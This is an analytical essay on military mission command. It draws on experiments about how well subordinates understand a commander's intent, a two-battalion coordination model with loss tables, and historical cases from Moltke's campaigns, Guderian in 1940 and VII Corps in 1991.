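The explanation that German commanders had too much discretion fits the events of 3 September best. If Kluck had stayed north of the Marne, the French Sixth Army would have met far more than one weak corps, and his other corps would not have had to march back. But Bülow's decision at Liège and Gronau's attack were also acts of discretion, and both helped. Moltke treated Auftragstaktik as a reason not to intervene, although German tradition did not force him to put up with Kluck. In August 1870, after General Steinmetz had blocked the roads of a neighbouring army, Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, replaced his general directives with direct orders and assigned the roads himself. He loosened control again when the armies no longer had to move so closely together.

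Christian Stachelbeck, in 1914-1918-online, counts among the key causes the poor communication between Moltke and his headstrong generals and the lack of an army group headquarters between the OHL and the armies. Such a headquarters, close to the front, could have learned on 2 September that Kluck was a day ahead. The commanders made things worse by reporting little unless they wanted help. Sonnenberger finds no sign that they used aeroplanes or liaison officers to keep each other informed.

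Historians disagree about whether the OHL had too much information or too little. Sonnenberger quotes Robert Citino, who describes Moltke as a victim of information overload, alone with a mountain of paper that he had no time to read. Holger Herwig's history of the battle suggests that he had too little information. Both could be true, since a dozen operations officers were handling messages from eight armies, and Moltke could have a cluttered desk in Luxembourg without knowing where Kluck was. For the right wing in September, Herwig's view is supported by the fact that the OHL heard nothing for two days from the two armies that mattered most.

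Moltke did not give his armies a clear intent. The OHL was in much closer touch with the Sixth Army, on the left wing in Lorraine, than with the right wing, but coordination was poor there too. The OHL sent officers to the Sixth Army on 17, 25 and 30 August, and the army's chief of staff drove to Luxembourg on 2 September. One visitor brought neither a map nor written orders, and the Bavarian Crown Prince, who commanded the army, sent him back to tell the OHL that it should either give the prince freedom or direct him step by step. On 30 August another visitor left the impression that capturing the French positions around Nancy was essential, but the next day the OHL explained that it was not urgent. Closer contact mostly meant that Moltke's indecision reached the army sooner. On the right, he ordered three different kinds of campaign in nine days, and did not say what mattered most when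 Kluck could not both guard the flank and press the attack.

The German right wing was exhausted and short of troops. Some of Kluck's men had marched 500 kilometres in a month, and 60 percent of the First Army's motor vehicles had broken down. The First and Second Armies together had shrunk from 580,000 men to 372,000. Casualties and illness account for about 46,000 of the difference, and most of the rest had presumably left with the corps sent to East Prussia or to besiege fortresses. With two more corps, the Germans might have filled the gap between the two armies. But tired, weakened armies have more reason to stay together, so exhaustion and low numbers better explain why the gap was so dangerous than why it opened.

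The French had recovered by the Battle of the Marne, where they and the British had 459 battalions against the 262 of the three German right-wing armies. Moltke could have prevented some of the confusion by setting a clear order of priorities and putting a commander on the spot, and the right wing would then probably have retreated later or in better order. But it would still have been outnumbered, at the end of a very long march, and facing an enemy whose reinforcements were arriving by train.

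## Is intent understood, and does mission command work?

Kluck and Moltke understood the First Army's task differently in September 1914. It is hard to know how typical this was, because historians pay most attention to the misunderstandings that mattered. Researchers have since tested, mostly in small peacetime experiments, whether subordinates understand a commander's intent well enough to act as the commander would wish.

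Surveys and officers' testimony provide most of the evidence on whether armies that profess mission command practise it. Evidence on whether it makes them fight better comes from comparisons of past armies, which are much harder to interpret.

### Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) describes an experiment with four American battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him.

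An investigator next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not carry out their tasks but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The written intent contained enough information to guide them in both cases. The battalion commander said what he expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders said what they would do. He then judged whether the answers matched.

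Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, which gave 32 decisions. The battalion commanders counted 17 as matching the expected decision, but the researchers doubted six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected decision by accident. In the other three, the decision was quite different from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

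| What counts as a match | Decisions out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander said it matched | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the three accidents | 14 | 44% |
| The same, without the three different decisions either | 11 | 34% |

These percentages are rough. Even if all 32 decisions had been independent, a result of 53 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 69 percent. They were not independent, since each company commander decided twice and each battalion commander led four of them. Every company's orders also included an intent statement, so the experiment can't show how much the statement helped.

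The company commanders who matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They also referred to the battalion commander's intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. Those who failed to match generally did not refer to the intent. One wanted to move his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way. A few would not act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned task although an event nearby endangered the whole operation. In some cases, the company and battalion commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant.

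A clearer intent statement might have prevented the disagreements over terms, but it would not have improved anyone's knowledge of how long a company takes to move. Shattuck found no sign that company commanders did better if they had served longer under the same battalion commander, although their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. Sixteen people are too few to rule out such an effect.

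### Must the subordinate do what the commander would have done?

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, thinks Shattuck's standard may have been too strict. In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), he points out that the battalion commanders compared each answer with the action they had in mind, without asking whether it was one of several that would have served their intent. If the brigade commander expects the battalion to cross the river at the ford and it uses borrowed boats instead, its decision fails Shattuck's test but may still serve the brigade's purpose.

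American doctrine supports Stewart's more generous standard. In his foreword to *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016), Lieutenant General Robert Brown uses a diagram that shows the commander's intent as a box with the commander's ideal solution at its centre. A subordinate's solution may fall in a corner of the box, and the commander accepts its distance from the ideal as a risk. The commander needs to correct only solutions that fall outside the box.

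By this standard, at least the 14 decisions in the middle row of the table were acceptable and made for sound reasons. Some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected may also have been acceptable, but the march across the enemy's front surely was not.

The strict standard still measures something useful, because when subordinates do exactly what the commander expects, the commander can tell the gunners and neighbouring battalions what to prepare for. Stewart accepts that this helps coordination, but worries that it suppresses subordinates' own ideas. For example, a battalion that finds boats has more options, but someone then has to tell the gunners.

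### What commanders write

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 statements of commander's intent from brigade and battalion exercises at the U.S. Army's National Training Center in California. They sorted the contents into seven types of information, including the mission's purpose, the result wanted, the sequence of the plan, and "anti-goals", which are outcomes the commander does not want. According to Stewart, 34 of the 35 statements described the result wanted, but only eight gave any higher-level goals. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which was already elsewhere in the order.

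Klein suggested that the goals might be missing because nobody in the exercise was playing the division or corps. But commanders elsewhere also filled their intent with the plan. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that observers at another American training centre often saw company commanders issue, as "intent", lengthy guidance that was hard to distinguish from the plan. Klein also examined a larger collection of 97 statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words.

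One brigade commander at the National Training Center was proud of his intent statements, but most of one long statement told each unit what to do. Later in the rotation, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander replied, with some frustration, that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. This short answer gave the battalion a reason for its task.

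Stewart compared Klein's results with surveys of 76 Australian and 103 British military personnel, who rated what an intent statement should contain. The purpose of the mission ranked third in the Australian survey and fourth in the British one, but seventh in the American statements. He suggests that American commanders tend to use intent to guide subordinates towards a particular solution, while the British and Australians use it to set limits. However, the British ranked the plan above the purpose, and the Australians ranked it just below. The American data also came from what people wrote, while the other data came from what people said they valued, so a survey of American officers might have produced similar results to the other two.

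A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the task, its purpose, or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent and about 30 percent chose the task. This is better evidence that British and American attitudes differ, but it does not show what either group does under pressure.

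### Later experiments

Stewart also reviewed eight studies for Stouffer and Farley (2008), *Command Intent*. None repeats Shattuck's experiment exactly. In an Australian exercise in 2000, Peter Murphy gave commanders short descriptions of events and asked them to rank four possible responses. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their superior. Agreement among subordinates therefore doesn't show that they have understood their commander.

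Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 people in a headquarters spread over several countries to mark statements about what the commander wanted as true or false. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better overall, but only because they were better at rejecting false statements; all the teams recognised true ones about equally well. Stewart suggests that orders concentrate on what the commander wants, so people need some unwritten knowledge of the commander to recognise what he does not want. If Stewart is right, commanders could help distant teams by stating more anti-goals (what they do not want), which were the rarest type of information in Klein's sample.

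Leggatt also found that participants in the non-English-speaking countries did worse than the others but felt just as confident, so asking subordinates whether they had understood would have missed the problem.

The wording of the intent also matters, according to *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007). In a simulated law enforcement task, leaders and subordinates ranked possible actions, and the researchers measured how closely the rankings agreed. When missions changed unexpectedly, the rankings agreed more if the intent explained the values for setting priorities than if it listed the leader's preferred actions. The experiment compared two ways of writing intent, but in a setting quite different from battle.

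### What a backbrief can catch

A backbrief lets the commander find misunderstandings before the operation starts. Suppose the commander of 1st Battalion tells the brigade commander that he will cross the bridge, occupy the orchard and wait. The brigade commander notices that this leaves out the road and the other battalion, and corrects him while everybody is still in camp. This works much better than asking whether he has any questions, because someone who has misunderstood an order often has none.

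But the backbrief usually covers the plan as everyone expects it to unfold. Two commanders can agree on how to cross a bridge and still disagree about what to do if it is down. They can also use the same word to mean different things, as some of Shattuck's commanders did. If both are wrong about the enemy, the backbrief may not reveal the mistake. And if the neighbouring battalion isn't in the room, nobody may notice that the two battalions' plans conflict.

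Shattuck's company commanders had briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders, yet about half of their later decisions failed to match the battalion commanders' intent. Backbriefs may still help, since agreement might have been even lower without them, but the result suggests that commanders should ask about more than the expected plan. Shattuck noted that subordinates need the intent only after events have departed from the plan, when the situation in which the commander wrote it no longer exists.

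He proposed turning his experiment into a training exercise. A battalion's second-in-command writes three to five reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded too easily. The commander and each subordinate reason aloud about the reports separately, on video, and then watch the recordings together. By comparing their reasons as well as their decisions, they can see where they agreed only by accident.

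Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a simpler version with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each leader presented two scenarios and asked "what if" questions about them for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, the subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched the leader's more closely than before. The researchers had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice, or from talking together for an hour about anything. Also, some of the leaders were captains whom the researchers had picked at random to act as company commander for the session. Still, the method takes little time and covers what an ordinary backbrief leaves out.

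### Do armies practise what they profess?

In 2019 the U.S. Army quoted its chief of staff, General Mark Milley, as saying that soldiers "preach Mission Command" but do not always practise it in their daily work. General Stephen Townsend, who led training and doctrine, said that many in the army found the idea "confusing or insincere".

Some of the confusion comes from the doctrine. In *Mission Command: The Need for Disciplined Initiative*, Alexander (2020), a U.S. Army major, counts twelve rewrites of the relevant manuals since 2003. Alexander also objects to Townsend's remark that mission command is "just good leadership". If mission command meant only that, any successful commander would count as evidence for it, and nobody could test whether it works.

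In a 2019 War Room article, retired colonels Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell reviewed 52 papers on mission command by students at the U.S. Army War College. The students said one obstacle to mission command was excessive bureaucracy in garrison, where soldiers live and work between exercises and deployments. For example, soldiers had to fill in a travel risk worksheet before going on holiday. In focus groups, lieutenant colonels, colonels and senior sergeants doubted that the captains, majors and sergeants below them knew enough to run training at home. Orsi and Mundell think leaders also fear for their own careers if a subordinate fails, and add a checklist or another level of approval whenever something goes wrong. The students and the focus groups were not random samples of the army, so we cannot infer from them how common the problem is.

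Orsi and Mundell believe that commanders allow much more freedom in the field, partly because it is hard to micromanage units spread over many kilometres. Brown writes that American soldiers had consistently practised mission command in more than a decade of combat. But Nigel Aylwin-Foster, a British brigadier, wrote that American commanders and staffs early in the Iraq war were reluctant to deviate from precise instructions. Klein's plan-heavy statements also came from field exercises, though from the early 1990s. Stewart adds that subordinates can also demand detail, because people without careful training tend to prefer detailed direction, especially when the risk is high.

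In *Transforming Command* (2011), the historian Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies. The American and British armies wrote mission command into their doctrine in the 1980s, while the Israelis had practised something similar in their early wars without much formal doctrine. Shamir argues that each army interpreted the German idea through its own culture, and that all three fell short of it in practice. American managerial habits favoured central control, and the Israeli army's performance in Lebanon in 2006 suggested that its older habits had weakened. His cases explain well why copying a manual is not enough, but they can't show how much mission command helps in battle, because the armies also differed in size, training, equipment and enemies.

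### Do they fight better?

The argument that mission command wins battles relies heavily on the example of the German army in the Second World War. Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, wrote in *A Genius for War* (1977) that German ground soldiers, man for man, inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50 percent higher than they suffered. He said this held in attack and defence, and whether or not the Germans were outnumbered.

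Measuring the casualties each side inflicts per man can make the smaller side look more effective than it was. If 10,000 Germans fight 20,000 Americans and each side loses 1,000 men, the Germans have inflicted ten casualties per 100 men and the Americans five, so the Germans look twice as effective even though the losses were equal. This effect can't explain a higher German rate in battles where the Germans had more men, but they were outnumbered in most of the fighting against the Western Allies.

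Dupuy also built a model that predicted the result of a battle from the number of troops, their weapons, the terrain, air support and other conditions. The Germans did better than it predicted, with 100 of them worth about 120 British or American soldiers. He attributed the difference to their greater combat effectiveness, but it also includes the effects of anything he left out of the model or weighted wrongly.

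For example, Dupuy's model multiplied a force's strength by 1.5 if it was defending a prepared position. If the correct figure was 1.8, the Germans' 20 percent advantage would disappear in every battle where they defended such a position, since 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. But the same correction would make German attackers look better, so it can't remove an advantage that appeared in both attack and defence.

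In a 1986 article in *Military Affairs*, the American officer and historian John Sloan Brown argued that Dupuy's choice of battles too often set ordinary American divisions against some of Germany's best, such as its armoured divisions. Dupuy defended his results, but the objection is serious, because comparing elite units with average ones is weak evidence of how two whole armies command their troops.

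Even if the German advantage was real, mission command was only one possible cause. Martin van Creveld used Dupuy's figures in *Fighting Power* (1982), a comparison of the German and American armies, and credited the Germans' freedom of action as one cause among many. The German army tried to recruit each division from one region and sent replacements forward in groups, while the Americans sent theirs individually to units full of strangers. Such cohesion could make soldiers fight well under any type of order, as could the years of combat experience that many German officers had by 1943.

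Omer Bartov's *Hitler's Army* (1991) also challenges the argument from cohesion. He found that heavy losses on the Eastern Front repeatedly destroyed the small groups of comrades who supposedly held the army together, and he gave more weight to Nazi ideology and brutal discipline. The German military executed more than 10,000 of its own men during the war, while the Americans executed one for desertion.

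In *When the Odds Were Even* (1994), Keith Bonn studied the fighting in the Vosges mountains of eastern France in the winter of 1944–45 because the two sides were more evenly matched than usual. Forested terrain and bad weather took away much of the Americans' usual advantage in aircraft and numbers, but they still beat the Germans. This is useful evidence against a general German superiority, but it comes from one campaign, and many of the German units there were hastily assembled.

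A comparison of units in the same army that had similar training but different amounts of freedom would be more informative. The later German army is a weak test because its commanders lost freedom while it was also running out of fuel, air cover and trained men. Hitler increasingly forbade them to withdraw without permission. If freedom was the main source of German effectiveness, that effectiveness should have declined as he tightened control, but the shortages could also have caused a decline.

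## When does initiative help and when does it harm?

A hypothetical case with only two units can isolate the effect of freedom to act in a way that comparisons of past armies can't, but it leaves out most of what happens in war. In such a case, the effect of initiative depends mainly on how much the units need each other and whether they know that they do.

### Two battalions and one number

Suppose two battalions are due to attack at 06:00 from different directions, but conditions on each battalion's ground make another time better. Let t₁ and t₂ be the best changes, in hours, for the first and second battalions. If t₁ is 1, the first battalion would do best to attack at 07:00. Both numbers average zero because the staff chose 06:00 sensibly. Each has a variance of 1, so the best time is typically about an hour away from 06:00. The two numbers are independent, and each battalion sees only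 its own.

The battalions then choose the changes they actually make, a₁ and a₂. The total loss is:

(a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + d(a₁ − a₂)²

The first two terms are the penalty for attacking at a time that doesn't suit the battalion's own ground. The third is the penalty for attacking at different times, and d is the importance of coordination. d is close to zero if the enemy can't move, and large if he can turn his whole force on whichever battalion arrives first.

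With a fixed plan, both battalions attack at 06:00 whatever they find, so a₁ and a₂ are zero. The loss is t₁² + t₂², which averages 2.

With unrestrained initiative, each battalion attacks at the time that suits it best, so a₁ = t₁ and a₂ = t₂. The first two terms are then zero, and the loss is d(t₁ − t₂)². Because t₁ and t₂ are independent, their variances add, so (t₁ − t₂)² averages 2 and the loss averages 2d.

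With guided initiative, the battalions still can't talk, but both know d. The first battalion can only assume that the second's change in time will average zero. It therefore chooses a₁ to minimize (a₁ − t₁)² + d·a₁², which gives a₁ = t₁/(1 + d). If d is 3, it moves a quarter of the way towards its preferred time. The second battalion does the same, and the loss averages 2d/(1 + d).

With full information sharing, both battalions know t₁, t₂ and d. They set the average of their attack times to the average of the two ideal times, which adds no coordination loss, and then choose how far apart to attack. If the ideal times differ by y and the actual times by x, the loss is (x − y)²/2 + d·x². This is smallest when x = y/(1 + 2d), which gives an average loss of 2d/(1 + 2d).

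| Importance of coordination (d) | Fixed plan | Unrestrained initiative | Guided initiative | Full information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 1.82 | 0.95 |

Unrestrained initiative beats the fixed plan when d is below 1 and does worse when d is above 1. Guided initiative always beats the plan, but its advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. When d is 10, battalions that can't talk to each other should hardly deviate from 06:00. If they can talk, they cut the loss by about half.

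Talking helps most when both battalions have the same problem. Suppose d is 3 and both would do best to attack an hour late. If they can talk, they both wait an hour and lose nothing. If they can't, each waits only 15 minutes, in case the other is on time, and the loss is 1.125. But if one would prefer to be an hour late and the other an hour early, they only learn by talking that they have to compromise. Each shifts its attack about nine minutes toward the time it prefers, and the loss is 1.71, not much better than the loss of 2 if both follow the plan.

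### When both battalions get d wrong

Now suppose that d is 3 but both battalions think it is 0.5. Each moves two-thirds of the way towards its preferred time instead of a quarter. The loss from attacking at the wrong time for their own ground falls from 1.125 to 0.22, but the loss from attacking apart rises from 0.375 to 2.67. The total is 2.89, so the battalions would have done better to ignore what they saw and follow the plan.

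One mistaken battalion is enough to cause this. If the first battalion thinks d is 0.5 and the second knows it is 3, the loss is 2.19, still worse than under the plan.

Overestimating d is much safer than underestimating it. If d is 3 and both battalions think it is 10, they move too little and the loss is 1.70, which is between the losses under guided initiative and under the plan. However much they overestimate d, they never do worse than the plan. When d is 3 and both battalions have the same estimate, initiative becomes harmful only if that estimate is below 1. A commander who doubts that subordinates have understood should therefore exaggerate the need to stay together. But exaggeration can also increase the loss, because battalions that think d is 3 when it is really 0.25 lose 1.16 instead of 0.4.

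A commander can convey d to subordinates in the intent, although nobody would write it as a number. The brigade commander at the river did so by telling the two battalions to stay close together so that the enemy could not beat them one at a time. If the intent had stated only the purpose, cutting the road, each battalion would have had to guess d. Given how often the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment misread what their superiors wanted, some would probably have guessed badly.

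The model leaves out the correlation between the battalions' conditions, which are rarely independent because the same rain falls on both. Correlation makes initiative safer, because a battalion stuck in the mud can guess that its neighbour is stuck too. If the correlation between t₁ and t₂ is 0.5 and d is 3, the loss from guided initiative falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The plan in the model is right on average, but if a real plan rests on a mistake about the enemy, the loss from sticking to it is more than 2. Messages in the model also arrive instantly and take no effort to send. Because the loss grows smoothly, the model doesn't represent cases like artillery fire, where being ten minutes early can be far worse than being ten minutes late.

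The value of d may also change during the operation, when the enemy acts. Kluck's being a day's march ahead of Bülow mattered fairly little to the German right wing at the start of September 1914, but it mattered enormously a week later.

### Shared aims and divided loyalties

Economists have studied problems like this since the 1950s. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group of people with the same interests and beliefs who make different decisions using different information. The theory is about who should know what, and what rule each member should follow. The two battalions are a team when both know d, but when only one does, they no longer share beliefs, so the theory's usual assumptions don't hold.

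The theory also suggests that no staff could calculate how much freedom to give a real army. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that when the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution and the loss is quadratic, some of the best rules are linear, meaning that each unit multiplies what it observes by fixed numbers, as the battalions do. But Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

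Subordinates also don't always want the same thing as each other or their commander. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a company with two divisions, using a model very similar to the one above. Each division manager knows his own division's conditions and cares more about his division than the other one. The managers can exaggerate, because nobody can check what they report. The company can either let headquarters make both decisions after hearing from the managers, or let the managers talk to each other and then make one decision each.

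When coordination is very important, it seems obvious that headquarters should make the decisions. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a summary of the research for general readers, points out that American politicians used this argument after the attacks of September 2001, when they said that the intelligence agencies needed a single director to coordinate better.

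Alonso and his colleagues found a flaw in this argument. When coordination matters more, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions and imposes a compromise. The managers expect this, so they exaggerate more, and headquarters learns less from them. But when the managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes each more willing to adjust to the other. Each can then get a response with less exaggeration, so they learn more from each other. Brandts and Cooper (2025) describe the same difficulty with store managers, who know more about customers than their superiors do but may have strong reasons not to report what they know truthfully.

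The result depends on how much the managers' interests diverge. In the model, a manager who cares equally about both divisions gives his own a weight of 0.5, and one who cares only about his own gives it a weight of 1. If the weight is above 0.5 but below 17/28 (about 0.61), letting the managers decide is better however important coordination is. Having headquarters decide is better only when the managers are fairly selfish and coordination is fairly important.

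The table applies the formulas in the paper to the two battalions, with d = 3.

| Weight each commander gives his own battalion | Commanders talk, then decide for themselves | Brigade hears both and decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.901 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.98 |

Decentralization wins when the weight is 0.6, but only by about a quarter of one percent. Even when the commanders care only about their own battalions, the better arrangement beats the other by only about 8 percent. Both arrangements are much better than guided initiative without communication, which loses 1.5 even if the commanders are completely loyal. At this value of d, whether the battalions' information reaches someone matters much more than who makes the decision.

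Selfishness also does less damage in this model than misunderstanding. A commander who cares only about his own battalion still bears half the cost of attacking apart, so he acts as if d were 1.5 instead of 3. If two such commanders can't talk, the loss is 1.68, compared with 2.89 for two loyal commanders who think d is 0.5. Real commanders may be more selfish, since someone who wants personal glory may ignore even his own half of the cost.

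### Königgrätz and Spicheren

The Prussian army's wars of 1866 and 1870, both fought with Moltke the Elder as chief of staff, provide examples of useful and harmful initiative. On the morning of 3 July 1866, the Prussian First Army attacked the Austrians near Königgrätz while the Second Army marched to hit them from the side. Sonnenberger recounts that a messenger brought General Bonin, who commanded a corps of the Second Army, the king's permission to advance before his own superior's orders arrived. Bonin waited for the orders anyway, and his leading troops did not move until 9:30.

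General Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards had just received an order to take up defensive positions and go no further. He advanced without waiting for a new order, and around midday he brought relief to Prussian troops who were close to defeat in a wood called the Swiepwald. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. The General Staff later presented him as a model of marching to the sound of the guns, but according to a biography that Sonnenberger cites, the commander of the division in the wood had asked him for help. Alvensleben therefore knew what his neighbour needed, which made departing from the order much less risky.

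General Steinmetz had no such message when he departed from Moltke's plan four years later. He commanded the First Army at the start of the war against France. Moltke wanted the Second Army to hold the French in front while Steinmetz crossed the river Saar and struck them from the side and rear. In an order of 3 August, headquarters told Steinmetz that it intended both armies to act together in the battle. Instead, he moved straight towards the French at Spicheren across the roads reserved for the Second Army, cutting off its leading troops from its main body.

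The Prussians won at Spicheren on 6 August but lost about two men for every French casualty, whereas at Königgrätz the Austrians had lost about four men for every Prussian. Steinmetz's move also ruined the chance of surrounding the French just inside their border. His army achieved its own purpose of beating the enemy in front of it but made the larger purpose harder to achieve.

Initiative by lower-ranking commanders was more useful at Spicheren. According to the General Staff's account, the Prussians had to attack the heights to make enough room for their troops after crossing the Saar, and nearby commanders marched towards the fighting to support the attack. A division that joins a battle adds to the force there, whereas an army that starts its own battle may block everyone behind it.

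Steinmetz had been told about Moltke's concept. The order mentioned combined action, and the General Staff's later study stressed how often Moltke had explained his concept. Steinmetz may have misunderstood how much the roads mattered, or he may have cared more about his own army's success. A clearer explanation might have helped if he had misunderstood, but if he was putting his own army first, Moltke had to restrict what Steinmetz could do.

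Moltke chose to restrict him. In the following days, only royal headquarters could assign or change the armies' roads and directions. Some orders went directly to corps, although it is unclear whether Moltke meant to bypass the army commanders or was just coping with slow communications. The Third Army kept broad freedom, while the First and Second, which had to move close together, lost much of theirs after 11 August. When the armies later began their pursuit, Moltke went back to general directives for all three. Tightening control where the armies could get in each other's way, and relaxing it when they no longer could, is roughly the policy that the two-unit model supports.

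Tighter control didn't make Steinmetz a reliable subordinate. Moltke could take over the roads, but he still relied on Steinmetz to judge when to attack. Steinmetz hid the location of his headquarters to preserve his independence. On 14 August, when one of his divisions engaged the retreating French near Colombey, he ordered it to stop fighting. Sonnenberger notes that ambiguous orders from Moltke may have encouraged this caution. Four days later, Steinmetz attacked head-on near Gravelotte before the decisive attack on the French flank had started, and his army suffered terrible losses.

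General François, another independent general, did less harm in East Prussia in 1914 because there were fewer neighbouring units to disrupt. He had orders to defend Königsberg, but he attacked the Russians at the border without telling his army commander. The army learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won, and nobody punished him. But a few days later, the army was trying to surround another Russian force, and other units were relying on his timing. He delayed his part of the attack on his own judgment, and Ludendorff had to press him twice.

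### Guderian beyond the Meuse

Heinz Guderian's advance in May 1940 is probably the most famous case of initiative that worked. His corps of three armoured divisions crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. The next day he turned two of them west, towards the Channel, before the infantry had caught up. The third stayed behind at first, with an infantry regiment, to hold the heights south of Sedan.

His superiors worried about the long, thinly held flank this created. In his memoir *Panzer Leader*, Guderian writes that Kleist, his immediate superior, ordered him to halt on the evening of 15 May. He protested by telephone and got permission to continue for another 24 hours. On 17 May Kleist halted him again and accused him of ignoring orders, and Guderian asked to be relieved of his command. Rundstedt, the army group commander, sent General List to settle the dispute. List upheld the halt but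 allowed a "reconnaissance in force", provided that Guderian's headquarters stayed where it was.

Guderian took this as permission to keep attacking. He ran a telephone line from his official headquarters to a forward one so that his superiors could not monitor his orders by radio. His troops reached the Channel coast on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

The disagreement was largely about how much the tanks and the infantry needed each other. If the French had been able to attack the gap between them in strength, the tanks should have waited. But the French had sent the Seventh Army, an important part of their reserve, towards the Netherlands, and on 16 May the French commander-in-chief told Churchill that he had no strategic reserve. The French attacks on the flank were too small and too late to stop the Germans. Guderian was right that speed mattered more than keeping the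 tanks and infantry together, and waiting would have given the French time to make the flank as dangerous as his superiors feared.

Guderian's success doesn't show that he had good enough reasons for his confidence. In 1914 Kluck also ran ahead of his neighbour and trusted that the enemy was beaten, but the French had troops to send against him. The two generals' decisions look quite similar if you ignore what the French did next. The main account of Guderian's reasoning is also his own, written after the war, when he had a reputation to defend.

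Guderian's telephone line is hard to justify even though he won. In the two-unit model, initiative is most valuable when each unit knows what the other is doing, but Guderian was hiding his movements from the people who coordinated him with other units, knowing they might stop him. A subordinate can have good reason to act without permission, but if he advances in secret, others can't protect his flank.

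### VII Corps in 1991

Critics of the American VII Corps in the Gulf War make the opposite complaint, that it gave up speed to stay synchronized. The main task of this armoured corps of about 146,000 soldiers was to destroy the Republican Guard, but part of the Guard escaped. General Schwarzkopf had brought the corps's attack forward from 25 February to the afternoon of the 24th because the offensive was going better than expected, but the corps stopped for the first night of the ground offensive. In his memoir, *It Doesn't Take a Hero* (1992), he complained that it moved too slowly and cautiously.

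The corps commander, Frederick Franks, replied in *Into the Storm* (1997), written with the novelist Tom Clancy. He wanted several divisions to hit the Guard together instead of one after another. On the first night, the 1st Infantry Division was still clearing lanes through the Iraqi defences, and a British armoured division had to pass through after it. Continuing in the dark would have strung out the corps and increased the risk of units firing on each other. Franks thought the pause let the corps reach the Guard on 26 February with its divisions together and enough fuel to keep fighting.

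Franks had good reason to worry about units firing on each other, since friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action in the war. His corps also beat the Guard divisions it fought, with few losses, but Schwarzkopf was complaining about the Iraqis it never encountered.

Both generals could claim to be defending coordination. Franks wanted his divisions to arrive together. Schwarzkopf needed the whole corps to keep up with the rest of the offensive, because the U.S. Marines further east were advancing quickly and the Iraqis had begun to leave Kuwait. The time Franks spent keeping the divisions together made it harder for the corps to close the trap. In the model, d can be large both within a corps and between that corps and its neighbours, and an action that reduces the loss at one level may increase it at the other.

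It is hard to say whether a faster VII Corps would have caught the rest of the Guard. It might have reached the escape routes in time or arrived short of fuel with its divisions scattered. The ceasefire, whose timing Franks did not choose, also ended the pursuit after 100 hours. The case is stronger evidence that synchronization slows an advance than that Franks should have moved faster.

### Hierarchies and networks in the laboratory

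*Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency* (Powley and Nissen, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the structure of groups playing ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 people have to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Each player receives two clues at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten. No player gets enough clues to find the answer alone.

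The players were 136 graduate students, mostly military officers and government employees. Some groups worked as a hierarchy with a senior leader, four team leaders and twelve team members. Each team worked on only one of the four questions, and the software hid other teams' posted clues from it. Other groups worked as a flat network, which the researchers called an "Edge" organization, where anyone could share any clue with anyone else and see everything posted.

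The researchers also tried to change how much the players trusted each other. They told some groups that their members were well qualified and shared information freely. They told others that colleagues often withheld information, and warned them about "moles and free-riders". Each game lasted about 45 minutes.

The flat network did best when the players were given the trusting instructions, but was slower than the hierarchy when they were given the suspicious ones. Neither the structure nor the instructions alone had a significant effect on speed, but the combination did (F = 30.7, p < 0.001). The flat network with trusting instructions was more accurate than all the other groups, which did about equally badly.

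Powley and Nissen published the averages only as graphs, but the differences can be estimated from their statistical tables. If the conditions had equal numbers of players, the trusting network was about five to seven minutes faster than the trusting hierarchy, and the suspicious hierarchy was faster than the suspicious network by a similar amount. Players in the trusting network also got nearly one more of the four questions right than those in the other conditions. These differences are substantial for a 45-minute game.

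The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The 136 players were in groups of 17, which apparently made eight groups, two for each combination of structure and instructions. The analysis treated each player as a separate result, but players in the same group saw many of the same clues and could copy each other's mistakes. One talented or muddled group could have produced much of the difference. Powley and Nissen asked for the experiment to be repeated, with careful checks that the instructions changed the players' trust.

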